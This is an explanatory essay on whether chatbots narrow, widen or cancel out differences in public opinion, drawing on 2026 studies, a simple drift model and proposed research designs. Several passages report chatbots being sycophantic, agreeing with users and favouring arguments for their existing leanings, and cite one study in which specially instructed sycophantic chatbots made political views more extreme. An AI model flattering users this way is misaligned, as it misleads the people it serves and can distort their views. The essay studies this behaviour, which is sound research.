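Some writers expect chatbots to bring people's opinions closer together. John Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the Financial Times in March 2026 found that all the most popular chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate views that fit expert opinion. Grok guided conversations toward the center-right on average. Burn-Murdoch calls chatbots "technocratising", a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to an essay by Dan Williams. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes Williams's view that social media moved influence away from experts and language models are moving it back. Public opinion would converge only if people accepted these nudges and kept the resulting views.

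Others expect polarization because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in early 2026, will strengthen this tendency. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, such agreement can make individuals more confident without bringing the population closer to the truth.

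The most direct test so far favors convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

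The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but did not detectably widen it compared with no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected AI advice to widen the gap.

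Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its tendency to agree with them. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made political views more extreme, but those chatbots had special instructions and the standard models they tested had no effect, so the two studies don't conflict. However, most of the 30 decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were not political, and some had a correct answer. People may be less willing to take advice on abortion than on a stock-market forecast.

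The results also cast some doubt on the idea that competition will make chatbots more agreeable. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and a comparison of 102 other models showed no trend toward greater sycophancy. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose an AI for personal advice, just over half chose the sycophantic one.

A third possibility is that rival campaigns use equally good tools and their effects cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues describe politics as a contest in which influence goes to whoever out-persuades their rivals, so a better tool gives little advantage if everyone has it. In the drift model, suppose one chatbot pulls opinion toward 70 and another toward 30, each with a push of 0.01, and fading is 0.05. Average opinion stays at 50. If the first chatbot's push doubles to 0.02, average opinion settles at 52.5, compared with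 55.7 without the rival.

Opposing effects also cancel out only if people hear both sides. If half the population uses only the first chatbot and half only the second, the two halves settle at 53.3 and 46.7. The average is still 50, but the halves are almost 7 points apart.

### What would tell the predictions apart

Researchers would need to track the spread of opinion as well as the average.

| Prediction | Average opinion | Spread of opinion |
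|---|---|---|
| Convergence on chatbots' views | Moves toward the chatbots' position | Narrows |
| Polarization through agreement | May hardly move | Widens |
| Cancellation, with people hearing both sides | Hardly moves | Changes little |

National polls could not provide a clear answer, because many other things change opinion and because opposing effects that cancel out look the same as no effect. Researchers could try to distinguish these two cases by studying contests in which only one side used the tools. To measure how people influence each other, they could randomly assign different versions of an assistant to whole communities, such as university campuses, and then survey both users and non-users. Such a study would need many communities, since each would count as little more than a single observation.

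The existing data cover only parts of this. WildChat records a year of conversations but not people's opinions before and after. Conlon and Schwardmann measured convergence within one session. Velez and colleagues followed opinions for longer, but on only one policy. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are well placed to collect better data, because they can randomize what their chatbots do and observe the same users for much longer. Outside researchers could do some of this with a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers, much as others have already done with social media feeds.
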